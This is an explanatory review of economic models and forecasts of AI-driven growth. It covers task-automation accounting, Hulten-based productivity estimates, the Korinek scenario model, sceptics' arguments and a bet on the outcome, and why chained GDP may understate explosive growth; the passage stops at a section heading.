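No official statistics record which tasks machines do. Jones and Tonetti therefore asked ChatGPT to list at least 100 essential tasks for each sector and estimate how far firms had automated each one at different dates. In private business, the tasks left to people shrank by 1.7 percent a year. With σ = 0.3, concentrating workers on fewer tasks raises labour productivity by 1.7/0.7, or 2.4 percent a year. Their measure of labour productivity grew only 2.3 percent, so the baseline is about −0.1 percent. Better machines then account for all the growth in TFP:

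−0.1 + 0.35 × 3.6 ≈ 1.2 percent a year

The calculation also assumes that the tasks firms automate take at least as much labour as the average remaining task, so the baseline is an upper bound and the gap is a lower bound.

To measure automation's total contribution, Jones and Tonetti ask what would have happened if machines had kept improving but had never taken over another task:

| Sector | TFP growth per year | Yearly fall in people's tasks | Gap, percentage points | TFP growth lost without new automation |
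|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private business, from 1950 | 1.2% | 1.7% | 3.6 | 87% |
| Agriculture, from 1950 | 3.3% | 2.0% | 3.2 | 28% |
| Computers, from 1987 | 12.8% | 4.2% | 9.5 | 20% |
| Motor vehicles, from 1987 | 1.7% | 2.4% | 5.5 | 57% |
| Retail, from 1987 | 1.7% | 1.6% | 8.5 | 50% |
| Software, from 1987 | 1.8% | 3.2% | 3.8 | 50% |

If machines had taken on no new tasks after 1950, TFP growth in private business would have been 87 percent lower. Machines did a third of the tasks in 1950, and as those tasks got cheaper, capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero. Even very fast progress in machines would then have added almost nothing to growth.

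Automation's share of past growth depends on how automation is defined. The moment when a task switches from people to machines contributes nothing to growth. *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a Markus' Academy summary of a February talk, puts automation's share at around half. The figures in the table come from the March version of the paper, which puts the gap at 3 points or more in every sector. The January version put it at 5 points or more and found that freezing automation in 1950 would have eliminated essentially all TFP growth.

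The results depend even more on ChatGPT's estimates than on these revisions. If people's tasks in private business shrank only half as fast as ChatGPT's answers imply, the lower bound on the gap falls from 3.6 points to 0.1 and the baseline rises to as much as 1.1 percent. Better machines would then no longer have to account for most of the growth. The choice of σ matters less, since freezing automation would still have removed at least 57 percent of TFP growth with σ = 0.1.

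### Two simulated futures

To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti add a feedback loop. Better ideas improve machines, which take over more tasks and raise output, and a constant share of output pays for research into more ideas. They set β, which measures diminishing returns to research, at 3.

In Jones's May slides, which give newer results than the March paper, growth rises from 2 percent a year to only about 3 percent late this century if AI continues the past pattern of automation. Income per person would be 4 percent above its old trend in 2040 and 15 percent above it in 2060. For the next 75 years or so, it would hardly matter whether machines can eventually do every task or 3 percent of tasks stay with people forever.

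In the other scenario, "Moore's Law Everywhere", machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth reaches 7.3 percent in 2030 and 13 percent in 2040. Income is 3.2 times its old trend in 2040 and 23.5 times by 2050. In the March version, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

This scenario starts in 2020 with growth of 4.7 percent a year, well above the US average since then, so its dates already look too early. It also treats all machine tasks alike, although some machines, such as power plants, improve far more slowly than computers.

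Jones and Tonetti measure the strength of the feedback with a number, Φ. If Φ is above 1, growth explodes. They approximate it as

Φ ≈ (growth in people's productivity at their tasks + x/(1−σ)) / growth of output

where x is the yearly fall in people's tasks. With people improving 0.5 percent a year, output growing 3 percent, σ = 0.3 and x = 1.7 percent, Φ is about 1. The full calculation gives 0.95, which implies that growth would eventually reach 19 percent a year, though only after a very long time. With x = 4 percent, as in the computer industry, Φ is about 2.

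### Could automation go much faster?

Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040. It argues that robots will match typical workers around the end of this decade, and that σ stops mattering once people are no longer the weak link. It attributes the slow growth in Jones's paper almost entirely to his low σ, which it reports as 0.2 in a later version.

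The speed of automation seems to matter more, judging by the approximation for Φ. Raising x from 1.7 to 4 percent has the same effect as raising σ from 0.3 to 0.7. If σ rose only to 0.5, Φ would be 1.3 and growth would eventually explode. But in a one-equation version of the model, growth starting at 2 percent a year would take more than 160 years to explode.

Suppose output grows 30 percent a year and machines multiply as fast as output. The share of tasks left to people would then have to shrink by roughly a fifth every year if σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is 0.2, or by an eighth if it is 0.5. Historically, that share has shrunk by about a sixtieth a year.

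Some cognitive work is already changing faster than that, including the research tasks that OpenAI hands to its agents. But OpenAI's figures cover only OpenAI and don't show how much work firms across the economy have handed to AI. Bayesian Investor assumes that similar progress will extend to physical work, citing research on robot dexterity. That research is much weaker evidence about rewiring an old building or caring for a confused patient at night, two of the jobs that Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep for decades.

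Earlier technologies spread slowly. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* notes that the first commercial power station opened in 1882, but electricity didn't overtake steam as the main source of power in the US economy until 1920. Electric lighting and personal computers each took 30 years to reach half of households. AI software could spread faster because many firms already have the computers and internet connections it needs. Robots still have to be built and installed, so this history is a better guide to robots than to software.

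One of the more specific criticisms in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) is that the model in the January version assumes each new idea improves machines at every task by the same proportion, whereas companies have a strong reason to direct research at bottlenecks. The objection is fair, but companies had that reason in the past too, so the historical rate of automation already includes its effect. Automation would speed up only if AI made bottlenecks easier to solve than they used to be.

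Coey also points out that the model doesn't separate AI research from other research, so AI can't speed up its own improvement. This is probably the model's most important omission, because β is far lower for chips than the model's value of 3. The Moore's Law scenario captures some of the effect by making machines improve faster, but it still ties research to total output. AI could also make research easier in general. If β fell from 3 to 2, Φ in the historical scenario would rise to about 1.4, but the one-equation version would still put the explosion more than a century away.

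Another suggestion is to add digital workers, whose number grows with investment in AI. But this model already includes machines that do people's tasks, so adding digital workers changes the results only if they can do more tasks than those machines, or do them more cheaply.

### Does history limit σ?

Jones and Tonetti's σ of 0.3 and GATE's default of 0.61 both draw on studies of how easily capital replaces labour. Jones and Tonetti cite a review that estimates this elasticity at 0.3 and newer studies with values from 0.4 to 0.7. When wages rise, firms can also automate more tasks, so the measured elasticity should be higher than σ, the elasticity between tasks. If so, the historical estimates are an upper limit on σ, and GATE's default is near the top of their range.

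But that limit reflects how firms organised production in the past. A company can redesign a product or service to need fewer human tasks, as shops did with self-checkout. If AI makes such redesigns much easier, the old estimates could be too low.

*AI and Scale* (Lashkari, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason for caution about using old capital-labour estimates to predict how AI replaces workers. Training an AI system for a task has a fixed cost, so AI is most competitive where a firm can use the system many times. In the paper's model, applied to computer vision, the elasticity between AI and labour depends on these costs rather than being fixed. This matters less for σ, the elasticity between tasks, since making AI cheaper at reading scans doesn't make scans a better substitute for surgery.

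### If people move to the remaining tasks

The free-software and cognitive-labour examples keep people in their current tasks, which makes the gains look small. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, workers move to the remaining tasks as machines take over the others, but growth is still slow in the historical scenario because machines take over so few tasks each year.

The simulations may be too optimistic about how easily people move between tasks. They treat all workers as equally able to do any remaining task, but an accountant can't quickly become an electrician. On the other hand, the model lets a machine replace a person at a task but not help that person do it better. Coey notes that people often use AI as a partner, so better AI could also speed up the tasks that still need people. The historical accounting doesn't rule this out. Its baseline estimate is near zero, which suggests that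 people have barely improved at their own tasks, but if ChatGPT overestimated automation by a factor of two, they may have improved by about 1 percent a year.

Moving workers would matter most if automation went very far. Suppose machines did 95 percent of today's work, measured by cost, in unlimited amounts, but could never do the rest. With σ = 0.3, output would rise 3.6-fold if nothing moved to the remaining tasks, and as much as 72-fold if everything freed by automation moved to them and was equally useful there. Over 50 years, output would grow by 2.6 percent a year in the first case and up to 8.9 percent in the second. After that, growth would fall to the rate at which people improve at the last 5 percent of the work, which Jones and Tonetti assume is half a percent a year.

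## How much growth do economists expect in the next 15 years?

Most economists who have published a forecast expect AI to add between 0.1 and 1.5 percentage points to annual growth over about a decade. Many of them use the same short formula, so readers can see which inputs they disagree about.

### One formula, two answers

The formula comes from Hulten's theorem. If a technology makes some tasks cheaper, the economy's TFP rises by the cost saving multiplied by those tasks' share of GDP. If tasks worth 5 percent of GDP become 20 percent cheaper, TFP rises by 1 percent. For small changes, this holds for any elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ), so the argument about weak links hardly matters here.

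Daron Acemoglu applied the theorem to AI in 2024. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, used the same version:

TFP gain over ten years = exposed tasks × profitable share × labour cost saving × labour's share of costs

MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares their inputs:

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP from tasks exposed to AI | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
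| Share of those tasks where AI is worth the cost | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Labour cost that AI saves on each | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour's share of costs, adjusted for exposure | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | 10 |

Acemoglu's result is 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535, or about 0.66 percent of extra output over ten years, which adds about 0.07 points to growth each year. His 2024 paper put the ten-year total at 0.71 percent because it used a labour share of 57 percent instead of 53.5 percent. Aghion and Bunel get 0.68 points a year, almost ten times as much, because they multiply three moderately higher inputs.

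The estimates differ most in exposure. Acemoglu uses ratings of whether a language model could greatly reduce the time a task takes. Aghion and Bunel use a study of the abilities that jobs require. That study measured the share of tasks rather than of GDP, and Aghion and Bunel assume the two are similar. The higher figure probably includes many jobs that AI would help only a little. The lower one dates from 2023, before AI agents could do much.

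Acemoglu takes the profitable share from a study of computer vision, which found that firms would save money by using AI on only 23 percent of the tasks it could do, at the prices of the time. He keeps that share constant for ten years. Aghion and Bunel assume that the cost of computing falls by 22 percent a year, which raises the share to about half. The constant share is hard to defend. Epoch AI estimates that chip price-performance grows 49 percent a year, which means that costs fall by about 33 percent a year, even before any improvement in software.

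The estimates of cost savings come from a few trials. Acemoglu averages a 14 percent gain among customer service workers and a 40 percent gain in professional writing. Aghion and Bunel use the higher gain that the customer service workers reached after a few months, and add a trial in which programmers became 56 percent more productive. Acemoglu left that trial out because the task was so narrow.

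If half of the tasks exposed to AI could be profitably automated, Acemoglu's estimated ten-year gain would rise only to 1.4 percent. If half of all tasks were also exposed, the gain would be 3.6 percent. His forecast is therefore low mainly because he expects AI to affect few tasks. Anyone who thinks agents can now do half of all work should expect a gain several times as large as his.

Neither calculation includes new products or faster research. The boost to growth also ends once firms have adopted AI wherever it is profitable. Aghion and Bunel's second method, a comparison with earlier technologies, gives similar results. Labour productivity growth rose from 1.8 to 3.1 percent a year in Europe with electricity, and from 1.4 to 2.2 percent in the United States with computers and the internet. In both cases, growth later fell below its starting rate.

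### What the other forecasts assume

*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) collects 14 forecasts from 2023 to 2025, including those by the investment bank Goldman Sachs, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), the OECD, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania. Two academic teams expect more growth than these institutions: Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek; and Korinek and Suh.

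| Forecast | Extra growth per year | What grows | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Wharton | 0.15 points | GDP | Firms automate 23% of exposed tasks |
| IMF, for Europe | 0.2 points | Productivity | Acemoglu's method, over five years |
| OECD, 2024 | 0.25–0.6 points | TFP | AI saves 30% of the cost of a task |
| Goldman Sachs | 1.5 points | Labour productivity | Counted from widespread adoption |
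| BIS | 2.5 points | GDP | Productivity grows 1.5 points faster |
| Baily and colleagues | 2.8 points | Output | 30% gains on 60% of work, then faster innovation |
| Korinek and Suh | Total growth of 18% | GDP | Full automation within 20 years |

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. As in the Solow model, a rise in TFP eventually raises output per worker by about 1.5 times as much, so the OECD's 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points of TFP growth correspond to 0.4 to 0.9 points of labour productivity growth.

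The 14 forecasts are also not fully independent. Acemoglu, the IMF and Penn Wharton all use the 23 percent figure, which Acemoglu and Penn Wharton take from the computer vision study. BIS bases its 1.5 points on forecasts by Goldman Sachs and by Baily and colleagues, so its high figure mostly shows what would happen to GDP if those forecasts were right.

The highest figures describe growth if AI could do nearly everything, rather than the growth economists expect. Cunningham lists GATE at 30 percent, but quotes its lead author, Ege Erdil, as saying that he doesn't expect US growth to average that much over the next ten years.

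Newer estimates from economists are somewhat higher. *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2026), the OECD team's successor paper, covers 65 US industries and finds that AI could add up to 0.9 percentage points a year to TFP growth. In a talk hosted by the Canadian research institute MS2Discovery, the economist Jonathan Haskel presented projections based on investment in software, research and data rather than on counts of tasks. He and his co-authors estimate that AI will add as much as 1 point a year to US labour productivity growth, but only about 0.3 points in Europe.

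### Three scenarios for 2030

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) puts low and high expectations into one model. The Anthropic Institute published it, and its authors work for or with Anthropic, an AI company with an interest in how people see AI's prospects. Acemoglu, Benjamin Moll and other outside economists commented on a draft, but Anthropic didn't ask them to endorse the conclusions.

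The model uses five inputs to describe AI. Korinek and colleagues chose the 2030 values to illustrate a range and did not assign them probabilities.

| Input | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people's tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people or firms use AI for those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain when they do | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
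| New tasks for people per task automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

The first three inputs play the same part as in Acemoglu's formula. Multiplying the first two gives the share of work done with AI, which is 4, 12 or 30 percent. The model measures the productivity gain as a logarithm, so 123 percent becomes 0.8. With labour earning 60 percent of income, TFP in the extreme scenario rises by about

0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 14 percent

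The exact solution is 13.4 percent. The other two inputs determine how much work moves from people to machines. Every scenario assumes σ = 0.5, so it is hard to substitute one task for another.

| Result at the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth per year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| TFP, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
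| Capital stock, compared with no AI | +2.3% | +13.8% | +56.3% |
| Labour's share of income (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The 15 percent growth comes mostly from how quickly people start using AI. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 AI affected 14 percent of tasks and that people used it for a tenth of that work, or 1.4 percent of all work. In the extreme scenario, that share rises to 30 percent in three and a half years. As in GATE, the gain happens once, over a few years, so a slower rollout would mean lower growth.

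### How much capital the scenarios need

GDP rises more than twice as much as total factor productivity (TFP) in the extreme scenario because machines take over work and investors supply more machines. In the model, a 1 percent rise in the return on capital increases the supply of capital by 3 percent. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that this increase is larger than five years of saving at historical rates would produce. They chose the figure because companies can build computing capacity in a year or two and raise money for it worldwide.

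The model assumes capital worth about 3.5 years of output, and US GDP without AI would be roughly $34 trillion in 2030, so an extra 56 percent of capital would cost about $66 trillion. Even the substantial scenario would require about $16 trillion. Analysts expect the large cloud companies to spend $1.1 to $1.2 trillion a year from 2027. The larger GDP gains would probably arrive after 2030 unless AI can do the work with far less capital than the model assumes.

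Korinek and colleagues test part of this by varying how readily investors supply capital. If a 1 percent rise in capital's earnings brings in only 1 percent more capital, GDP in the extreme scenario is 21 percent above the path without AI. If investors supply unlimited capital at today's return, GDP is 43 percent above that path. The average wage changes even more, from 9 percent below the path without AI in the first case to 30 percent above it in the second.

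The model can't show how much capital AI needs because it treats computing as the same kind of capital as offices and trucks. Chips improve much faster than buildings, so the same amount of AI work may require far less spending on chips in 2030 than in 2026. A version with separate computing capital could connect the scenarios to the chip data.

### Why research adds so little

Faster research contributes almost nothing by 2030. The model uses the ideas equation from the first section, but research spending follows the same slowly rising share of GDP with or without AI. AI can therefore raise research effort only by raising GDP. In the extreme scenario, the extra research effort increases the growth rate of ideas from 1.67 to 2.02 percent a year. By the start of 2030 the faster growth has lasted only a short time, so the stock of ideas is 0.6 percent larger than it would have been. If research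 effort stayed that much higher forever, the gain would eventually reach about 10 percent.

This result follows from how the model treats research. Research uses the same mix of goods and labour as the rest of the economy, including physical work, so AI can't make it cheaper than everything else. Better ideas also don't improve AI in the model, so someone who believes that AI will speed up its own development has to enter a higher productivity gain by hand. The model therefore can't test the feedback loops in software and chips that Davidson and colleagues consider decisive. Korinek and colleagues call their research effect a likely lower bound.

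The model also leaves out robots, so AI affects only cognitive occupations, which employ 62 percent of US workers. This is largely why the projections stop in 2030. The model does not include improvements in the machines that already did tasks before 2024, though Jones and Tonetti found that such improvements were a major source of past growth.

Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* lists unresolved objections from the outside reviewers. Some thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment, and others thought the modest one understated what the data already show. Some doubted that occupations exposed to AI would shrink at all.

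### The case against double-digit growth

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), the economists Benjamin Moll and Alex Imas object to how casually people predict growth above 10 percent. They ask readers to work out how rich such growth would make the country:

| Growth per year | Income after 15 years | Income after 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.3× | 1.8× |
| 4.5% | 1.9× | 3.7× |
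| 10% | 4.2× | 17× |
| 16.6% | 10× | 100× |

Growth can't speed up instantly, so reaching a given level by 2041 would require even faster growth later. If growth stayed at 2 percent for five years, it would have to average almost 25 percent for the next ten to make the country ten times as rich.

Moll and Imas's own baseline is growth of 4 to 5 percent a year. This is at least double the current rate and implies a larger boost from AI than most of the forecasts Cunningham collected. These sceptics also differ widely from Acemoglu.

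The arithmetic is a strong argument against decades of double-digit growth, but a weaker one against a short burst. In the extreme scenario, GDP grows 15 percent in a year but is still only a third larger than it would have been without AI. Three years earlier, Erdil and Besiroglu named such a burst of automation as one of three drivers of explosive growth. The other two, a rapidly expanding AI workforce and the increasing returns to scale it makes possible, could keep growth high for longer, but only if AI can replace people across most of the economy.

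Moll has bet money on his view. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms that he and Andrew Ho agreed in August with the philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen. MacAskill's side wins if US real GDP per person in any quarter up to the end of 2033 is at least 15 percent above the highest level it had reached by a year earlier. His side staked $60,000 in total against $240,000 from Moll and Ho.

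At these odds, the bet breaks even if the chance of such growth is 20 percent. That isn't necessarily either side's forecast, because money may matter less to people in a much richer country. If such growth made a dollar worth half as much to the bettors, the break-even probability would be about 33 percent. MacAskill's winnings, however, would go to a charity working on AI safety or similar risks, where they might matter more.

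The bet also concerns a single year, so it is a poor test of the claim about tenfold income. MacAskill's side would win around the start of 2030 in the extreme scenario. If growth were 10 percent a year until 2033, his side would lose, even though nearly every economist on Cunningham's list would have been badly wrong.

### Why the two camps stay apart

Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) starts from Cunningham's division of forecasters, which separates AI insiders from economists and institutions. Its author, a sceptic of radical change, observes that the two groups remain far apart even when they have an incentive to find common ground, and suggests that the disagreement may be less about AI than about what each group believed before considering it.

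Conversable Economist reports that Jones expects AI to have modest effects on growth for a decade or two, even though he calls it probably the most transformative technology of the modern era and expects its abilities to keep growing very rapidly. More impressive AI models won't change his forecast much, because he already expects them. Evidence that firms are removing bottlenecks faster than in the past would matter more to him.

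Starting beliefs can't fully explain the disagreement, since Acemoglu and Aghion are both economists and their estimates differ by a factor of ten. They disagree about quantities that researchers can measure, such as how many tasks AI can do and how much it saves. Korinek and colleagues surveyed the public and found similar disagreement. About 30 percent of US adults expect AI to save no time by 2030, even on tasks that suit it, while 49 percent expect it to at least halve the time those tasks take. The median respondent's answers imply that GDP will be 8.6 percent higher than it would be without AI, which is close to the substantial scenario.

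### What has shown up so far

The clearest effect on GDP comes from building AI rather than using it. The economist Jason Furman estimates that the data centre buildout has raised US GDP by about 0.3 percent, or roughly $90 billion. That is far less than the large cloud companies spend, which makes sense because some of their data centres are abroad, the United States imports many of the chips, and some of the workers and money would otherwise have gone to other projects. The Anthropic Institute's model leaves out this boost to demand, so the boost can't be used to check the model's scenarios.

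Evidence of higher productivity is weaker. Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis found that about two and a half years after ChatGPT's release, US labour productivity was 1.9 percent above its 2015–2019 trend. That is roughly 0.7 percentage points of extra growth a year, more than Acemoglu expects and near the middle of the economists' range. But productivity can depart from a five-year trend for many reasons, and the pandemic came between the two periods.

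AI use was probably too limited to explain most of the gain. In late 2025, 18 percent of US firms used AI, and these tended to be larger firms, employing 32 percent of workers. Even firms that use AI apply it to only some of their work. Putting Korinek and colleagues' estimates for mid-2026 into the formula gives a total TFP gain of between 0.25 and 0.4 percent:

0.6 × 0.14 × 0.10 × (0.30 to 0.45)

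National statistics can't reliably detect an effect that small. All three scenarios also start from the same estimates of AI use in mid-2026, and almost all of the difference between them comes after 2027. Productivity growth in 2026 would therefore be poor evidence for or against the extreme scenario. The share of work that firms do with AI should distinguish the scenarios sooner, since it rises from 1.4 percent to 4 percent by 2030 in the modest scenario and to 30 percent in the extreme one.

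## Would GDP show an expansion driven by AI?

Even if AI's effect on output becomes far larger than today, GDP might capture only part of it, because real GDP gives little weight to goods that have become cheap. This matters when comparing projections, since some modellers forecast GDP and others forecast robots, electricity or computing power.

### How statisticians add up different goods

GDP at current prices is total spending on finished goods and services. To get real GDP, statisticians remove the effect of price changes so that only quantities count. They can't add computers to haircuts directly, so they value both at some set of prices.

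Until 1996, US statisticians calculated real GDP using the prices of a single base year, and measured growth depended heavily on which year they picked. *A Guide to the Use of Chain Aggregated NIPA Data* (Whelan, 2000) calculates that the US economy grew 4.5 percent in 1998 at 1995 prices, 6.5 percent at 1990 prices, 18.8 percent at 1980 prices and 37.4 percent at 1970 prices. Computing was so expensive in 1970 that the extra computers of 1998 count as an enormous amount of output at 1970 prices.

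The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which produces the US figures, now updates the prices every year. According to BEA's *Estimating Methods*, it calculates each year's growth twice, once at last year's prices and once at this year's, and takes the geometric mean:

growth factor = √(growth factor at last year's prices × growth factor at this year's prices)

It then multiplies the yearly factors together, or "chains" them. The result is close to an average of every good's growth rate, weighted by its share of spending:

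real GDP growth ≈ sum of (share of spending × growth in quantity)

US computer output grew 60 percent a year from 1996 to 1998, but Whelan finds that this added only 0.6 percentage points a year to GDP growth, because computers made up about 1 percent of GDP. Subtracting real computer output from real GDP would have put the contribution at 1.7 points. Chained real figures for the parts of GDP don't sum to the total, so estimating AI's contribution by subtraction will produce the same error.

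### A good that doubles every year

Suppose people at first spend 10 percent of their money on computing. The quantity of everything else they buy grows 2 percent a year at a constant price, while the quantity of computing doubles every year. If the price of computing falls by about half each year, its share of spending stays at 10 percent, but if the price falls by three-quarters, spending on computing halves each year.

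With a constant share, output in the first year rises 11.8 percent at the old prices and 7.3 percent at the new ones. The chained figure is 9.5 percent, and it stays the same every year. With a shrinking share, growth soon returns to 2 percent:

| Year | Computing's share, constant case | GDP growth | Computing's share, shrinking case | GDP growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9.5% | 10% | 8.2% |
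| 2 | 10% | 9.5% | 5.2% | 5.2% |
| 3 | 10% | 9.5% | 2.6% | 3.6% |
| 5 | 10% | 9.5% | 0.6% | 2.4% |
| 10 | 10% | 9.5% | 0.02% | 2.0% |

After ten years, people have 1,024 times as much computing in both cases. Real GDP is 2.5 times its starting level in the first case and 1.4 times in the second. Measured at the first year's prices, GDP would be about 100 times its starting level in both cases.

The chained figures are correct, because the price in a competitive market reflects what one more unit is worth to buyers, and in the second case one more unit of computing is soon worth almost nothing. This case corresponds roughly to an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5. It resembles the US since the late 1990s, where computers' share of business income has fallen.

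AI chips currently fit neither case. Spending on them is growing much faster than the economy, so their share of GDP is rising, and the same percentage increase in compute adds more to GDP growth each time. This contribution will stop increasing when the share stops rising.

### New goods after full automation

In the example above, growth slows because everything else improves slowly, as it does when people remain weak links. *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth* (Trammell, 2025) shows that growth can also slow when machines do all the work, if people start buying new goods.

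His example has two goods, and good 2 doesn't exist until the economy automates. People value each extra unit of good 1 less as they get more of it, but they value every unit of good 2 equally.

| Period | What happens | GDP growth | GDP growth if good 2 never appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | Output of good 1 grows slowly | 2% | 2% |
| Next 14 years | Productivity in both goods grows 30% a year | 30% | 30% |
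| After that | Productivity doubles yearly in good 1 and stops growing in good 2 | 1.5% | 100% |

During the 14 years, people have enough of good 1 that they prefer to spend all the gains on good 2. By the end, they buy 66 units of good 2 for every unit of good 1. The two prices are equal, so good 1 gets 1/67 of their spending. It keeps that share afterwards because its price halves each time its quantity doubles. GDP then grows by 100/67 percent a year, or 1.5 percent. That is slower than before automation, even though everyone is far better off.

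The last step makes the extreme assumption that productivity in good 2 stops growing. If that productivity grew 5 percent a year, GDP would grow about 6 percent. Machines that keep getting better at making old goods would probably get better at making new ones too, so the example shows that slow GDP growth is possible, but not that it is likely. Trammell doesn't consider it a very strong reason to expect slow growth. He thinks advanced AI would probably push world growth above 10 percent a year eventually.

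In a comment on the essay, Jess Riedel objected that the slowdown comes from people's tastes and has little to do with automation or new goods. GDP growth falls in the same way if both goods exist from the start and people get enough of good 1. Riedel therefore sees little reason to expect AI to cause such a shift more than past technologies did, and expects fast GDP growth as long as some people want things without limit, such as exploring other galaxies. Riedel is right about tastes, but the technology that automates the production of old goods may also make new ones possible, which would make a shift in spending more likely to coincide with automation.

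### Why the order of inventions matters

*When GDP Misleads* (Trammell and Jones, 2026) uses a similar example in which productivity grows 5 percent a year for food and 1 percent for string quartets. Once someone invents string quartets, spending moves towards them and GDP growth falls from 5 percent towards 1 percent. Real GDP is eventually higher in a world that never invents them, although people there are worse off.

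In *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (Trammell 2026), if the quartets later disappear, real GDP ends up lower than if they had never existed, even though people consume exactly the same food in both cases. Chained GDP depends on the path the economy took because each good's weight depends on how much people were spending on it while it grew. This dependence disappears only if everyone divides their spending in the same proportions, however rich they are. In reality, the poor spend a much larger share of their income on food.

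### When every good explodes but GDP doesn't

Trammell also describes an economy in which the output of each good becomes infinite at some date, while GDP grows at a constant rate. He compares the goods to books. Anyone can now get unlimited free copies of *The Canterbury Tales* online, so people spend their money on newer books.

In the model, a good costs one unit when it is a year from becoming free, half a unit when it is six months away, and so on. People can enjoy only a limited amount of each good. With the utility function he chose, they buy the following:

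| Years until the good is free | Price | Quantity | Spending | Growth in quantity, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.35 | 290% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.3 | 0.23 | 430% |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 4.6 | 0.046 | 2,170% |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 6.9 | 0.0069 | 14,500% |

In every row, spending multiplied by growth equals 1. People spend proportionally less on goods that grow faster, so GDP grows at a constant 400 percent a year. That figure depends only on the time scale. If goods took 200 years instead of one to go from their first sale to being free, GDP would grow 2 percent a year.

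The exact cancellation comes from the chosen equations, but a model with different equations can also produce steady growth. Horii (2024), in *Non-Exponential Growth Theory*, finds that a constant number of new goods per year can keep measured GDP growing, even if the quantity, quality and variety of goods don't grow exponentially. Steady GDP growth is therefore weak evidence that the underlying technology is improving steadily.

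New goods might keep an explosion from showing up in GDP. Trammell estimates a 50 percent chance that GDP growth never exceeds about ten times its current rate, which is roughly the threshold for explosive growth. This includes a one-in-three chance that something in fixed supply, such as natural beaches or human contact, permanently limits GDP before growth gets that high. These are personal judgements, and he gives a very wide range for the other outcomes. After 25 years of growth at 30 percent, the economy would be 700 times its present size, and nobody knows what people that rich would want to buy.

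### Why some modellers forecast physical output

Binder's yearly doubling refers to physical output. In *The AI industrial explosion part 1*, every industry grows at the same rate, so total output grows at that rate whatever prices the modeller uses to weight the industries. If people also kept buying the same goods, real GDP would grow just as fast.

The advantage disappears while the mix of industries is still changing. In *The AI industrial explosion part 2*, machinery and metal production double within months but electricity production takes years to double, so Binder finds no single date at which the economy as a whole doubles. He uses energy production as the best single measure because every industry needs energy.

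A forecast of robots, steel and electricity doesn't require guessing what people will want in 20 years. It is also more useful than GDP for questions about military strength, pollution or how quickly an economy will use up its resources. But it is of little use for judging living standards, partly because Binder keeps today's mix of consumer goods fixed and so leaves out new ones. Energy use also doesn't reflect gains in efficiency, such as those that have let the compute in the largest AI training runs grow much faster than their power use.

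Modellers could instead value future output at today's prices, but that brings back the problem with base years. Trammell imagines that someone discovers how to make caviar very cheaply and builds a car that runs on it. GDP at today's prices might grow enormously, although the world would look much the same.

### Free AI and work at home

Some gains from AI don't appear in GDP. If a household prepares its tax return with a free chatbot instead of paying an accountant $300, GDP falls by $300, unless the household spends the money on something else and the accountant finds other work. GDP also excludes unpaid housework, so it would count the purchase of a household robot but not the cooking and cleaning the robot did afterwards.

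Better AI at the same price can also go unrecorded in GDP. BEA generally adjusts prices for quality, so a better computer at the same price counts as more output. Doing the same for a chatbot would require measuring how much more useful this year's version is than last year's.

*GDP-B*, by Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, proposes adding the value of new and free goods to GDP. It estimates that value through experiments in which people choose between money and access to a product such as Facebook. If 150 million Americans would each want $100 a month to give up free chatbots, that access would be worth $180 billion a year, or about 0.6 percent of US GDP. If that value had built up over three years, GDP would have understated growth by about 0.2 percentage points a year. This is almost three times the boost that Acemoglu expects from AI, but tiny compared with explosive growth.

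Trammell argues that even perfect surveys would not solve the problem of changing weights. Trammell and Jones therefore estimate living standards from how much money people want in return for accepting a small risk of death, since people with better lives have more to lose. On this measure, the lifetime wellbeing of Americans has risen more than fivefold since 1940, compared with roughly a doubling by the usual method. But with an interest rate 4 percentage points above that on short-term government debt, the same measure shows a fall of more than half, so it isn't yet reliable enough to replace GDP.

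### Which projections can be compared

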